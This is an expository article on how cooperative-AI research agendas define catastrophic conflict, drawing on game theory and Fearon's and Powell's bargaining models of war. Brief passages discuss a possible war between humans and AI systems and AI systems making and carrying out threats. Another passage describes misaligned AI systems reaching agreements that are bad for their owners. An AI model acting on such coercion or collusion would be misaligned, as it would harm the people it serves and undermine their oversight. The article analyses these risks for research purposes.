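# How research agendas on AI cooperation have defined catastrophic conflict

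## Pareto efficiency, mixed motives and the puzzle of costly war

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems, and the people and organisations that use them, can solve problems of cooperation. Part of the field studies how cooperation might fail when several capable systems, built by different developers or acting for different people, compete for something they all want and leave everyone worse off than they had to be. Since 2020 researchers have published a number of agendas and risk reports on this danger, some of them concerned with catastrophe, and they now usually call it conflict. They took the definition from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and most of their ideas about causes from political scientists who study war between states.

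*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines conflict broadly, as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier. Roughly, this means that parties with partly shared interests could have reached a result that was better for at least one of them and worse for none. The definition doesn't require an attack or even hostility, so it includes the overfishing of a shared lake as well as wars and lawsuits.

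### Payoffs, equilibria and the frontier

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player wants an outcome, whatever the player cares about. The Pareto frontier is the set of possible outcomes in which no player can be made better off without making another worse off. Any other outcome is Pareto-inefficient, meaning at least one player could gain at no loss to the others. An outcome on the frontier can be unfair, such as when one player takes everything and any gain for the other would leave the first worse off.

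The standard prediction of where players will end up is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy by each player such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, used three classic games to show that an equilibrium can lie off the Pareto frontier. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the first player's payoff, "on" and "off" refer to the frontier, and "Nash" marks an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

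| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 (on) | 0, 0 (on) | 3, 3 (on, Nash) |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, 0 (on) | −1, 1 (on, Nash) | 0, 2 (off) |
| First defects, second cooperates | 0, −3 (on) | 1, −1 (on, Nash) | 2, 0 (off) |
| Both defect | −2, −2 (off, Nash) | −10, −10 (off) | 1, 1 (off, Nash) |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both players therefore defect, which produces the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient. Political scientists have long used this game to model arms races, in which both sides would gain if both disarmed, but neither wants to disarm alone.

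In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and cooperating means swerving. The game has two lopsided equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other dares. Both lie on the Pareto frontier, so drivers who settled on either would not be in conflict by the 2025 definition, even if the one who swerved resented it. But each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise, each daring one time in ten. Swerving and daring then both yield −0.1 on average, so neither driver is making a mistake, yet they crash in one meeting out of a hundred.

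Stag Hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation is best for both, is an equilibrium, and is the only Pareto-efficient outcome. But a hunter who doubts that the other will cooperate will choose the hare, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while the stag might bring 0. Both choosing the hare is also an equilibrium, since neither hunter gains by switching alone.

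"Mixed-motive", the other technical term in the definition, describes how far the players' interests agree. In a common-interest game, all parties rank the outcomes identically, as team-mates do when they win or lose together. Two agents that both want a prize only one of them can win do not meet this condition. At the opposite extreme is the constant-sum game, also called zero-sum, in which one party's gain is always another's equal loss. Mixed-motive games fall between these extremes, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. All three games in the table are mixed-motive, including Stag Hunt, where the hunters agree on the best outcome but disagree about some of the others.

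Many games lie between pure conflict and pure common interest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), another of the field's founding agendas, includes a count of the simplest games, those with two players and two actions each. There are 144 of them if payoffs only rank the outcomes, and the vast majority contain some common interest. Pure opposition is even rarer with three players, because at least two of them will usually have some reason to cooperate, if only against the third.

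The 2025 definition excludes constant-sum games because, when every gain is someone else's equal loss, no outcome can be better than another for everyone, so every outcome is Pareto efficient. This is true of chess and of dividing a fixed sum of money. A dispute over land can look like a constant-sum game too, but the possibility of fighting changes that, because fighting uses up resources.

### Why rational parties should settle

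*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the observation that wars are costly but keep recurring. Fearon, a political scientist, argued that however large the expected gains from a war, both sides would have done better to reach the same final result without fighting. He was disagreeing with the many historians and political scientists who saw little to explain in most wars. They thought leaders wanted these wars because they expected to gain more than they would lose, and that no settlement existed that both sides would have preferred.

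In a simple example, sides A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and fighting costs each side 10 whoever wins. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, a total of 80, whereas a peaceful split shares out the full 100. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest is at least as good as war for both sides, and any split strictly between those limits is better for both.

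Fearon called this interval the bargaining range. In general, if the whole prize counts as 1, A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the costs, here 20 out of 100, and does not depend on p. If A's chance of winning were 0.8 from the start, the range would move up to between 70 and 90, which would improve A's terms, but settling would still save the two sides a combined 20.

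The range compares settlements with what each side expects before the war. If A wins, it holds 90 after costs and B is at −10, so A would not swap that result for a 60–40 split. But if B had handed over the territory without a fight, A would have had 100 and B 0, which is 10 better for each. The same holds in reverse if B wins. Fearon took this ex post inefficiency, meaning inefficiency judged by the outcome that occurred, to be the central puzzle about war.

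For this result, Fearon explicitly assumed that there is one true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently, and that they can divide the thing in dispute as finely as they like. He also assumed that neither side likes to gamble with the stakes, which he thought true of nearly all state leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. Finally, he assumed that fighting is costly for both sides, so the argument doesn't cover anyone who enjoys fighting for its own sake. In this model, costs are relative to the stakes, so a state that cares little about the prize has a high cost of war even if it would lose few soldiers.

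### Fearon's three explanations

Since there is a range of deals that both parties would prefer to fighting, something must stop them from finding one or keeping to it. Fearon found three logically coherent explanations and emphasized two of them.

One is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose that A makes a single demand, which B can accept or answer with war, and that A does not know whether B's cost of fighting is 10 or 35, which are equally likely. B would accept a demand of 70 in either case. It would accept 95 only if its cost were 35, and otherwise they would fight, which gives A an expected 50. Demanding 95 gives A 72.5 on average, which is more than 70, so a rational A does so despite the 50% chance of war. B could announce its cost, but A would have no reason to believe the announcement, because a B with the high cost would gain by claiming the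 low one. Fearon proved that in a model of this kind costless announcements generally change neither the demand nor the risk of war. Only costly signals, such as mobilising troops, give A much information, and they can themselves make war more likely.

Private information about strength works in a similar way. If B privately believed its chance of victory was 0.7, it would hold out for 60 while A held out for 50, and no division of 100 would satisfy both. Fearon's example was the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan had no good way to correct the Russians, because they would have dismissed a claim of strength as a boast, and a full explanation would have exposed Japan's plan of attack.

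Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubted that private information could account for long wars, since after a few years of fighting both sides know each other's strength and resolve fairly well. Powell also pointed to Britain in 1939, which went to war as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. In standard models based on private information, better knowledge should have made a settlement easier.

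Fearon's other main explanation is the inability to commit. Both sides may know of a deal they prefer to war, yet one of them may have reason to break it later. Suppose the figures for the territory are yearly, and A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. A can promise to accept 60 a year permanently. But next year A could secure 80 a year by fighting and would accept no less, so B can count on at most 20 a year, whereas attacking now is worth 30 a year. Even if A gave up the whole of the first year's yield, B would do better to attack, provided it values each year at more than seven-eighths of the one before. Neither side has private information in this example, and B attacks because it expects a worse settlement later.

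Large advantages from striking first create the same difficulty. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A then needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking, but B will let A have no more than 55. Both sides still prefer peace to war, just as both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but neither can be trusted to keep the peace. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone had caused many wars. He thought they more likely narrowed the bargaining range and so made other problems worse. He also described a version of the problem in which the disputed object is itself a source of power. For example, Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

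Powell brought these cases under a single condition:

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

Here M(t) is what a side can secure by fighting at time t, V is everything there is to share, and δ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The right-hand side is the surplus that peace creates, which in the territory example is 100 − (50 + 30) = 20 a year. The left-hand side is the growth in what the rising side could take by force. When that growth exceeds the surplus, bargaining breaks down. A rise from 50 to 80 is enough if the parties are sufficiently patient, while a rise to 65 is not. The shift must be both large and quick, because a slow one leaves time to adjust the terms step by step.

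Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for war. If the territory must go entirely to one side, the other gets 0, though A could expect 50 from war and B could expect 30, so whichever side goes without prefers to fight. Fearon accepted the logic but doubted that this happened often, because most disputes involve several issues, and states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and he argued that convention and domestic politics ruled out having two candidates alternate. Powell went further and denied that indivisibility was a separate explanation at all. He argued that both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war if the loser could be bound to accept the result, which makes the problem one of commitment.

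Secrecy and the lack of an enforcer are both common, yet most disputes end without a war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had already conceded part of this, but answered that one has to know the mechanisms before asking what triggers them in one case and not another. He also left coordination failures off his list of causes, because he thought two states in a Stag Hunt could simply talk to each other. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* later included coordination failures in a longer list that builds on Fearon's.

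Fearon wrote about states, but his arithmetic also applies to other parties. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applied the bargaining model to a conflict between humans and AI systems of broadly human ability, and found both main explanations for war unusually strong there. People have trouble measuring what an AI system can do, so the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. AI capabilities may also jump, and such a sudden shift of power makes promises worthless. The territory example shows why Goldstein considered only systems of roughly human-level power. As A's chance of winning approaches certainty and its cost of fighting approaches zero, the least that A will accept approaches 100, so B could still settle in principle but would keep almost nothing.

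## The 2020 research agenda on conflict between transformative AI systems

Jesse Clifton applied the bargaining literature on war to AI in a January 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works to reduce the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. The agenda is mostly a list of open questions, with a few worked examples, on topics from the balance of power between states to the foundations of decision theory. It focuses on transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

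### What counts as a cooperation failure

Clifton wanted to prevent what he called cooperation failures, "a broad class of potentially-catastrophic inefficiencies" in interactions between actors equipped with transformative AI. These include destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. He did not specify how severe a failure must be to count as catastrophic.

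Clifton didn't define "inefficiency" either. He came closest when he described one way of settling a territorial dispute as Pareto-dominating war, meaning it is worse for neither side and better for at least one. Reading "inefficiency" as Pareto inefficiency throughout is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because the word has that meaning in the work on war that he was drawing on.

The phrase "actors equipped with" AI also includes people who use AI as a tool. Most research on the long-term risks of AI had considered systems that act as agents with their own goals. Clifton discussed such agents at length, but he pointed out that catastrophic cooperation failures could also happen between people who use narrow but powerful AI tools. For example, two governments that rely on AI for military planning could blunder into a war even if neither government's software had goals.

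### Greed, fear and the formal social dilemma

The only member of the class with a formal definition is the social dilemma. Informally, this is a game in which everyone is better off if everyone cooperates, but individually rational choices may lead to defection. The formal version applies to symmetric games with two players and two actions, and it uses four payoffs. A player gets R if both cooperate, P if both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if it meets all of these conditions:

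- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the lone defector or the lone cooperator.
- Greed, defined as T − R, is positive, or fear, defined as P − S, is positive.

Greed is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. If neither were positive, nobody would have a reason to defect. The table below applies the conditions to Clifton's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

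| Game | R | S | T | P | 2R and T + S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −2 > −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 | 0 = 0 | 1 | −9 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 > 2 | −1 | 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both greed and fear as motives. Chicken involves only greed, because a driver who expects the other to go straight would rather swerve than crash, and Stag Hunt involves only fear.

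Clifton presented Chicken as one of three classic social dilemmas, but with these payoffs it doesn't quite satisfy the definition. The third condition requires 2R to be strictly larger than T + S, and both are 0, so two drivers who took turns swerving would do as well on average as two who always swerved. This looks like a slip in the numbers. The game would qualify if the lone swerver lost 2 points instead of 1, and nothing else in the agenda depends on the difference.

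Clifton wrote that many of the cooperation failures of interest amount to mutual defection in a social dilemma. By the first condition, both players prefer mutual cooperation to this outcome, so it is off the Pareto frontier. A game in which one player keeps exploiting the other is harder to judge. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that outcome is on the frontier, because the exploiter gets 0 and can't do better. It is still worse than mutual cooperation by the third condition, because the two players together lose 3 points instead of 2, but that condition compares totals and doesn't test whether both players could gain.

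Social dilemmas can arise without hostility, and Clifton's examples included pollution and the overuse of shared resources as well as arms races. He thought many situations were too complicated to model as a game in which each player has only two actions. States that might go to war, for example, have private information, negotiate for months or years, and watch each other throughout. For those cases he drew on the bargaining models of Fearon, Powell and their successors.

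### Destructive conflict and peaceful bargaining

Clifton never formally defined destructive conflict. The gap is clearest in his definition of "peaceful bargaining strategies", which a large part of the agenda concerns. He defined such a strategy as a set of strategies, one for each player, that does not lead to destructive conflict and that rational agents prefer to a set that does. This definition assumes the reader already knows what destructive conflict is.

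According to a footnote, Clifton adapted the term from Fey and Ramsay, who study bargaining before wars and call a mechanism peaceful if the probability of war is zero whatever private information the players hold. In their models, a player can choose war, for example by rejecting an offer and attacking. This suggests that Clifton also thought of conflict as a kind of event, such as a war or the execution of a threat, and treated its inefficiency as a separate fact. If "destructive conflict" had simply meant an outcome that all parties could improve on, he would have had less need to add that rational agents prefer the alternative.

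The two ideas do not always coincide. Fey and Ramsay showed that when players have private information about their strength but know the costs of war, a settlement that always keeps the peace exists only if those costs are large enough. Suppose two sides dispute a territory worth 100. Each is either strong or weak, with equal probability, and only that side knows which. Equally matched sides each win half the time, and a strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8. A strong side then expects to win 65% of the time, so if war costs each side 10, it will accept nothing below 55. A weak side can pretend to be strong without penalty, so it will also hold out for 55, and the two demands add up to 110, more than the territory is worth.

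If war took 15 points from each side, a strong side would accept 50, so an even split would always prevent war. When war takes 10 points from each side, no arrangement can rule it out, even though every war wastes 20 points that the two sides could have shared. So wasteful conflict can occur even when no peaceful bargaining strategy would have prevented it.

Clifton questioned how far this result would carry over to AI. It requires the players to share prior beliefs about each other's strength and to agree on how strength translates into a chance of victory. If they disagree, they may have to bargain over these first. They could ask a third party to estimate the odds, but they would both have to trust it. The costs of war are also likely to be private information.

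### The simulated conflict

Clifton gives little attention in the agenda to Fearon's third explanation for war, that some stakes cannot be divided. He justifies this with an example adapted from Powell, in which two countries dispute a territory that is worth d to each and must go entirely to one of them. If one fights and the other surrenders, the fighter gets d and the other gets 0. If both fight, the first country wins with probability p and each loses c from fighting, so the first and second countries' expected payoffs are pd − c and (1 − p)d − c, respectively.

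With the figures from the earlier territory example (d = 100, p = 0.6 and c = 10), war is again worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second. Surrender is worth 0 to either. Whatever the other does, each country does better by fighting, so both fight.

Now suppose the countries agree on p, perhaps because they both trust a war simulator in which the first country wins 60% of the time. They could run the simulator once and give the whole territory to the winner. Their expected payoffs would be pd and (1 − p)d, here 60 and 40, which is 10 more for each than a real war. This works even though the territory is indivisible, because they can divide the chance of getting it in any proportion.

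Clifton concluded that the other two explanations for war, private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments, were more plausible. The example removes both by assumption. The countries already agree on p, so neither is privately optimistic about its chances. In Clifton's second set of payoffs, the simulated fight replaces the real one, so the loser cannot attack after the draw. A real loser could. If the second country lost the draw, it would have nothing, and a war would still be worth 30 to it.

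Powell compared a dispute over indivisible stakes to a contract dispute in which both parties would rather go to arbitration than pay for a trial. Arbitration helps them only if it is binding, because otherwise the loser can go to court anyway. For this reason, Powell counted indivisible stakes as a commitment problem.

Indivisible stakes can still do harm, because they make the parties depend on commitment in cases where they could otherwise manage without it. If the two countries could divide the territory 60–40, neither would gain by attacking afterwards, since war would give them only 50 and 30. The split would hold without a binding promise for as long as their relative strength stayed the same. A lottery, however, always produces a loser who would gain by attacking.

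It therefore matters whether AI systems will be better than states at binding themselves, and Clifton thought they might be. One model he described comes from Tennenholtz, who studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players do this, both programs cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other program would then defect.

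Clifton noted that, in practice, two robots might read each other's code and still be unable to verify that the code controls the hand that presses the button. He also cited an experiment by Quek in which people playing a war game went to war much more often when they could not make enforceable commitments.

### Threats as harm and as waste

Clifton's other main example of a potentially disastrous cooperation failure was extortion and other compellent threats, which are intended to make someone do something. He wrote that threats harm their targets and that carrying them out also seems inefficient, because the threatener, as in war, has to spend resources to do the damage and may face retaliation or legal action.

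In Clifton's simplest model, a threatener demands something such as resources, and the target either gives in or refuses. Without a threat, both get 0. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Both would have been better off if there had been no threat or if the target had given in, so the executed threat is Pareto-inefficient. When the target gives in, 5 points only move from one side to the other, so the argument from inefficiency doesn't cover that case, although coercion is on Clifton's list.

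Standard game theory suggests that in a single encounter between rational players the execution should never happen. After a refusal, carrying out the threat costs the threatener 2 points and can't change the target's mind. The target can work this out in advance, so it refuses, and the threatener has no reason to make the threat. But Clifton listed several ways in which this reasoning can fail:

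- A threatener who expects to make many threats may carry one out for the sake of its reputation.
- A threatener may be able to remove its own option of backing down, or make backing down expensive.
- People often punish others at their own expense. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or destroy the whole sum, and people typically reject unfair offers even though this leaves them with nothing. AI systems could act in the same way if humans control them, or if they learn similar habits by training alongside other agents.

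A party that can commit itself has a reason to do so before its opponent does. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other driver with no good choice except to swerve, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash. Clifton worried that AI systems or their overseers might similarly rush to commit to carrying out threats unless others met their demands. Transparency could reduce this danger, since a country that watches its rival closely may notice it building a doomsday device. It could also increase the danger, because committing first is only worthwhile if the other side can see the commitment.

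He sketched two possible remedies. In one, each side commits to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split of the prize, which must give both sides more than they would expect from the original contest. With the Chicken payoffs above, two drivers who randomise expect −0.1 each, so any split of a prize worth 1 would be an improvement. Because so many splits are acceptable, the two sides avoid disaster if they use the same rule for choosing one, but otherwise their commitments may clash and both may carry out their threats. Clifton admitted that the scheme was brittle, and suggested committing to a longer bargaining procedure instead of a single take-it-or-leave-it split.

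The other remedy is the surrogate goal, an idea Clifton credited to Baumann. A target that expects threats adopts an additional goal that it doesn't really care about, and arranges for the threatener to lose slightly less by carrying out a threat against that goal than against its real ones. In Clifton's numbers, the threatener loses 1.9 instead of 2, so it never does worse by aiming at the surrogate. The target must be just as likely to give in as before, since otherwise the threatener would have a reason to go back to the real goal. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses nothing it values.

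Clifton's proposal of surrogate goals suggests that he cared about the harm done to the parties as well as whether the outcome was efficient. When a threatener carries out a threat against a surrogate, the outcome is still inefficient, because the threatener loses 1.9 points and gains nothing, and both sides would be at 0 without the threat. But the target no longer loses 10 points. Clifton described the proposal as a way of limiting the downsides of cooperation failures.

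### Reasons for the framing

Clifton framed the problem this way partly because he was uncertain when transformative AI would arrive and what it would look like. He therefore discussed cooperation failures in fairly abstract terms that would apply to many kinds of interaction. Another reason was that he expected AI to change the nature of strategic interaction, because AI systems may be able to make credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another in ways that people can't.

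Another stated reason was that losses from inefficient bargaining may grow massively with the capabilities of the actors involved. Clifton gave no calculation to support this, but it is plausible, because actors who control more have more to lose and can do more damage. Such losses might also occur less often, however. In bargaining models, higher costs of war widen the bargaining range and, in Fey and Ramsay's model, can make a guaranteed peace possible. Greater capabilities could therefore make conflicts both rarer and much worse. They could also make one side's costs very low, in which case this reason to expect fewer conflicts would no longer apply.

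Clifton said he drew on international relations, game theory, behavioural economics, machine learning, decision theory and formal epistemology. His choice of the word "inefficiency" seems to come from these fields, since he closely followed the bargaining literature, which tries to explain the waste in war, though he did not say so. He warned that game theory might be a poor guide to some systems, because humans may make some of the decisions, and AI agents trained by evolution-like methods may follow a complicated set of rules of thumb that no utility function captures well. He was therefore not confident that the parties would use peaceful bargaining strategies by default, even where such strategies exist.

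According to the agenda's preface, the Center on Long-Term Risk was most concerned with threats that could lead to extreme suffering, but it intended the questions to be useful to people with a range of moral views and expectations about AI. A definition based on inefficiency suits that purpose because it can describe a failure between two parties without judging whose goals are better, although the preface does not make this connection.

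The editor of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, doubted that the agenda had such broad appeal. In a comment below the preface, he agreed that the work made sense for people who think preventing extreme suffering is far more important than preventing extinction. For others, he expected technical work on AI systems that are indifferent to humans to have more impact, because he thought that danger was more likely and easier to address directly. He allowed that the agenda might be important for research on strategy. His objection concerns Clifton's priorities and does not affect Clifton's account of cooperation failures.

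Later descriptions used looser terminology. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Priority areas*, an overview of its research, describes the whole agenda as ultimately aimed at reducing "risks of conflict", although conflict is only one member of Clifton's class.

Clifton also wrote that cooperation failures seem at first less likely if the arrival of transformative AI leaves a single dominant actor, at least once that actor has achieved dominance. He doubted it was that simple, because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest. He did not discuss the difficulty that an actor owning everything and giving up nothing would leave the world on the Pareto frontier, however badly everyone else fared.

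## Open Problems in Cooperative AI: cooperation as joint welfare

Clifton's agenda was about the ways cooperation can fail. Eleven months later, in December 2020, Allan Dafoe and seven co-authors proposed the research field of Cooperative AI in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and defined it by what successful cooperation achieves. Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and the others at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to the Centre's summary, the paper led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, which later published the 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

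*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* defines a problem of cooperation as a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. Cooperative AI is AI research aimed at helping people and machines find those improvements. The stakes can be tiny, as when a driver wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver would make room only if the first were sure to keep moving and not stay in the gap, but the first may have no way to promise that. Other examples are disarmament, climate change and pandemic preparedness, where the stakes run to trillions of dollars or millions of lives.

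### Conflicting interests and costly conflict

In the paper, "conflict" usually refers to conflicting interests, meaning how the agents' payoffs are related before anyone has acted. Dafoe and colleagues placed situations on a scale from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflicting interest. Pure conflicting interest is slightly broader than constant-sum games, because one agent's gain always means a loss for the other, but the two amounts can differ. They used "costly conflict" for war, which they treated as an outcome of failed cooperation, and followed Fearon and Powell on its causes.

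Game theorists had encountered the same ambiguity. *Conflict, interest and strategy* criticises Robert Axelrod's 1970 measure of conflict for capturing only how far interests clash, and not how likely the parties are to fight over them.

Whether players prefer different outcomes doesn't settle whether they end up in conflict by the 2025 definition. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes Rapoport and Guyer's classification of simple games, which has 21 "no-conflict" games, in which both players have the same favourite outcome, and 57 "conflict" games, in which they don't. Two hunters in Stag Hunt, a no-conflict game, are in conflict by the 2025 definition if they both settle for hares. Neither of the lopsided equilibria in Chicken, a conflict game, counts as conflict by that definition.

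Dafoe and colleagues gave an example in which cooperation fails although both players would be happy with the same outcome. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose one of two problems to work on. If both choose the first problem, each gets 1. If both choose the second, Row gets 1 and Column gets 0. If Row chooses the second and Column the first, Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. If Row chooses the first and Column the second, Row gets −0.1 and Column gets 0. Column does better with the first problem whatever Row does, so knowing Column's preferences would be enough for Row to choose it too. But if Row doesn't know them and thinks Column is more than about 48% likely to choose the second problem, Row will choose the second while Column chooses the first, and both will get less than 1.

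### Why pure opposition should be rare

Cooperation is impossible only when the players' interests are purely opposed, so the case for the new field depends partly on how common such situations are. The paper's count of 144 two-player, two-action games is based on how each player ranks the four outcomes. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which gives 576 pairs. As *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) explains, these reduce to 144 games if the order in which the actions are listed doesn't matter, and to 78 if it also doesn't matter which player is which. For any ranking by the first player, exactly one ranking by the second reverses it, so interests are purely opposed in 24 of the 576 pairs, or 6 of the 144 games. Another 6 are games of pure common interest, and the remaining 132 have mixed motives.

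This count of possible games doesn't show how often people or machines end up in each one. Dafoe and colleagues stated as a belief that pure opposition is also rare in the real world. Baumann made the same claim without data in his thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Thore Graepel, one of Dafoe's co-authors, co-supervised the thesis, so it adds little independent support.

The argument about a third player is stronger because it rests partly on logic. If every gain for A is a loss for B, and every loss for B is a gain for C, then A and C gain together. The exception is a set of separate two-player contests, such as three people who each play chess against the other two for money, but only if nobody can interfere in a match between the others.

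A third player also makes it less clear who is cooperating with whom. Suppose three people divide 100 by majority vote. Any two can agree to take 50 each and leave the third with nothing, which is cooperation between those two. But every division of the 100 is Pareto efficient for the group of three, so the group as a whole has no opportunity to cooperate.

Even two players with opposed preferences may have a common interest if one can pay the other. Suppose outcome X gives one firm 10 and another firm 0, while outcome Y gives them 4 and 3. The first firm prefers X and the second prefers Y, but if the first pays the second 4 to accept X, they end up with 6 and 4, which is better for both than Y. This wouldn't work if Y gave them 7 and 3. The game would then be constant-sum, with both outcomes totaling 10, so the second firm would want more than 3 to accept X and the first would pay less than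 3.

Machine learning researchers had nevertheless achieved many of their most famous results in games of pure opposition, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. Dafoe and colleagues thought this might be because such games are easier to solve. In a two-player zero-sum game, an efficient algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium, and each player's equilibrium strategy secures the best result that player can guarantee against any opponent. When motives are mixed, the safest strategy may miss most of the gains from cooperation. In Clifton's Stag Hunt, for example, choosing the hare guarantees 1 but gives up the chance of 3.

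*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* compared citations to check whether the field as a whole leaned toward studying conflicting interests. It used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers by the kind of interest they seemed to study, then looked at which of them other researchers cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), around 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

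"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" called the method a rough proxy. A keyword like "chess" identifies a topic, but a paper on chess might be cited for its search algorithm. Team games are also hard to classify, because teammates share a goal but compete against another team. The gap between the fields is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in emphasis. But at least 85% of the machine learning citations in the comparison went to multi-agent work that the keywords did not mark as purely competitive, so the figures don't show that most of this research was about pure opposition.

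### Preferences taken as given

Dafoe and colleagues wanted a technically precise scope for Cooperative AI because they feared the term would otherwise blur into others, such as "trustworthy AI" and "beneficial AI". They therefore took the agents' fundamental preferences as given and asked how agents with those preferences can do better together. They left the question of whether agents should have those preferences to others.

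The focus on joint welfare separates cooperative AI from most work on AI alignment, which tries to make an AI system want what its human principal intends. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls alignment a "vertical" problem because the human has priority over the machine. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems between two or more principals, all of whose preferences matter. If alignment succeeds completely, a person and their AI system have purely common interests, and the remaining problems are in their dealings with other people and systems. According to the paper, researchers on vertical problems had paid too little attention to bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment.

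If two AI systems have goals that their owners never intended, they could reach an agreement that is excellent by their own preferences but bad for both owners. This is successful cooperation if the systems' preferences are taken as given. Whether it is also good for people depends on alignment, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* leaves largely outside the field of cooperative AI.

The paper also distinguishes two perspectives on a cooperation problem. From the individual perspective, a researcher tries to help one agent achieve its goals among others, usually by improving its abilities. From the planner perspective, the researcher tries to improve welfare across a population through rules, institutions or policies. The two overlap, since an individual who wants to cooperate may have to work out what would bring the group to the Pareto frontier. But Baumann pointed out that someone taking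 the individual perspective may also ask how to exploit an opponent, which a planner would try to prevent.

Baumann built a simple version of the planner. Two learning agents played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, each starting with a 25% chance of cooperating. A third program, the planner, observed their actions and gave them extra rewards or punishments. It chose these by predicting how the agents would change their behaviour in response, with the aim of maximising the sum of their rewards. The agents learned to cooperate when the planner was active, whereas they usually learned to defect without it. When Baumann switched the planner off after 4,000 rounds of training, cooperation lasted in some games but needed continued intervention in others. The planner's predictions relied on knowledge of how the agents learn, which a real authority would rarely have in such detail.

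### Joint welfare and Pareto improvement

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* makes joint welfare its central idea but gives no rule for combining payoffs into a single score, whereas Baumann's planner adds them. A footnote describes cooperation as a Pareto-superior set of actions, chosen when an inferior set was also possible. On this reading, joint welfare rises only if nobody loses. The paper also mentions a weaker standard, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

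*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors include Clifton and Dafoe, describes a game in which joint welfare can rise without a Pareto improvement. Each of two players chooses B or S. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. If both switch from S to B, the total rises from 4 to 5, but the second player's payoff falls from 2 to 1, so the switch isn't a Pareto improvement. It does pass the Kaldor-Hicks test if payoffs can be transferred like money, because the first player could give the second 1.5 and leave both with 2.5.

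Different rules for measuring joint welfare recommend different outcomes here:

| Outcome | First player | Second player | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared fair coin decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

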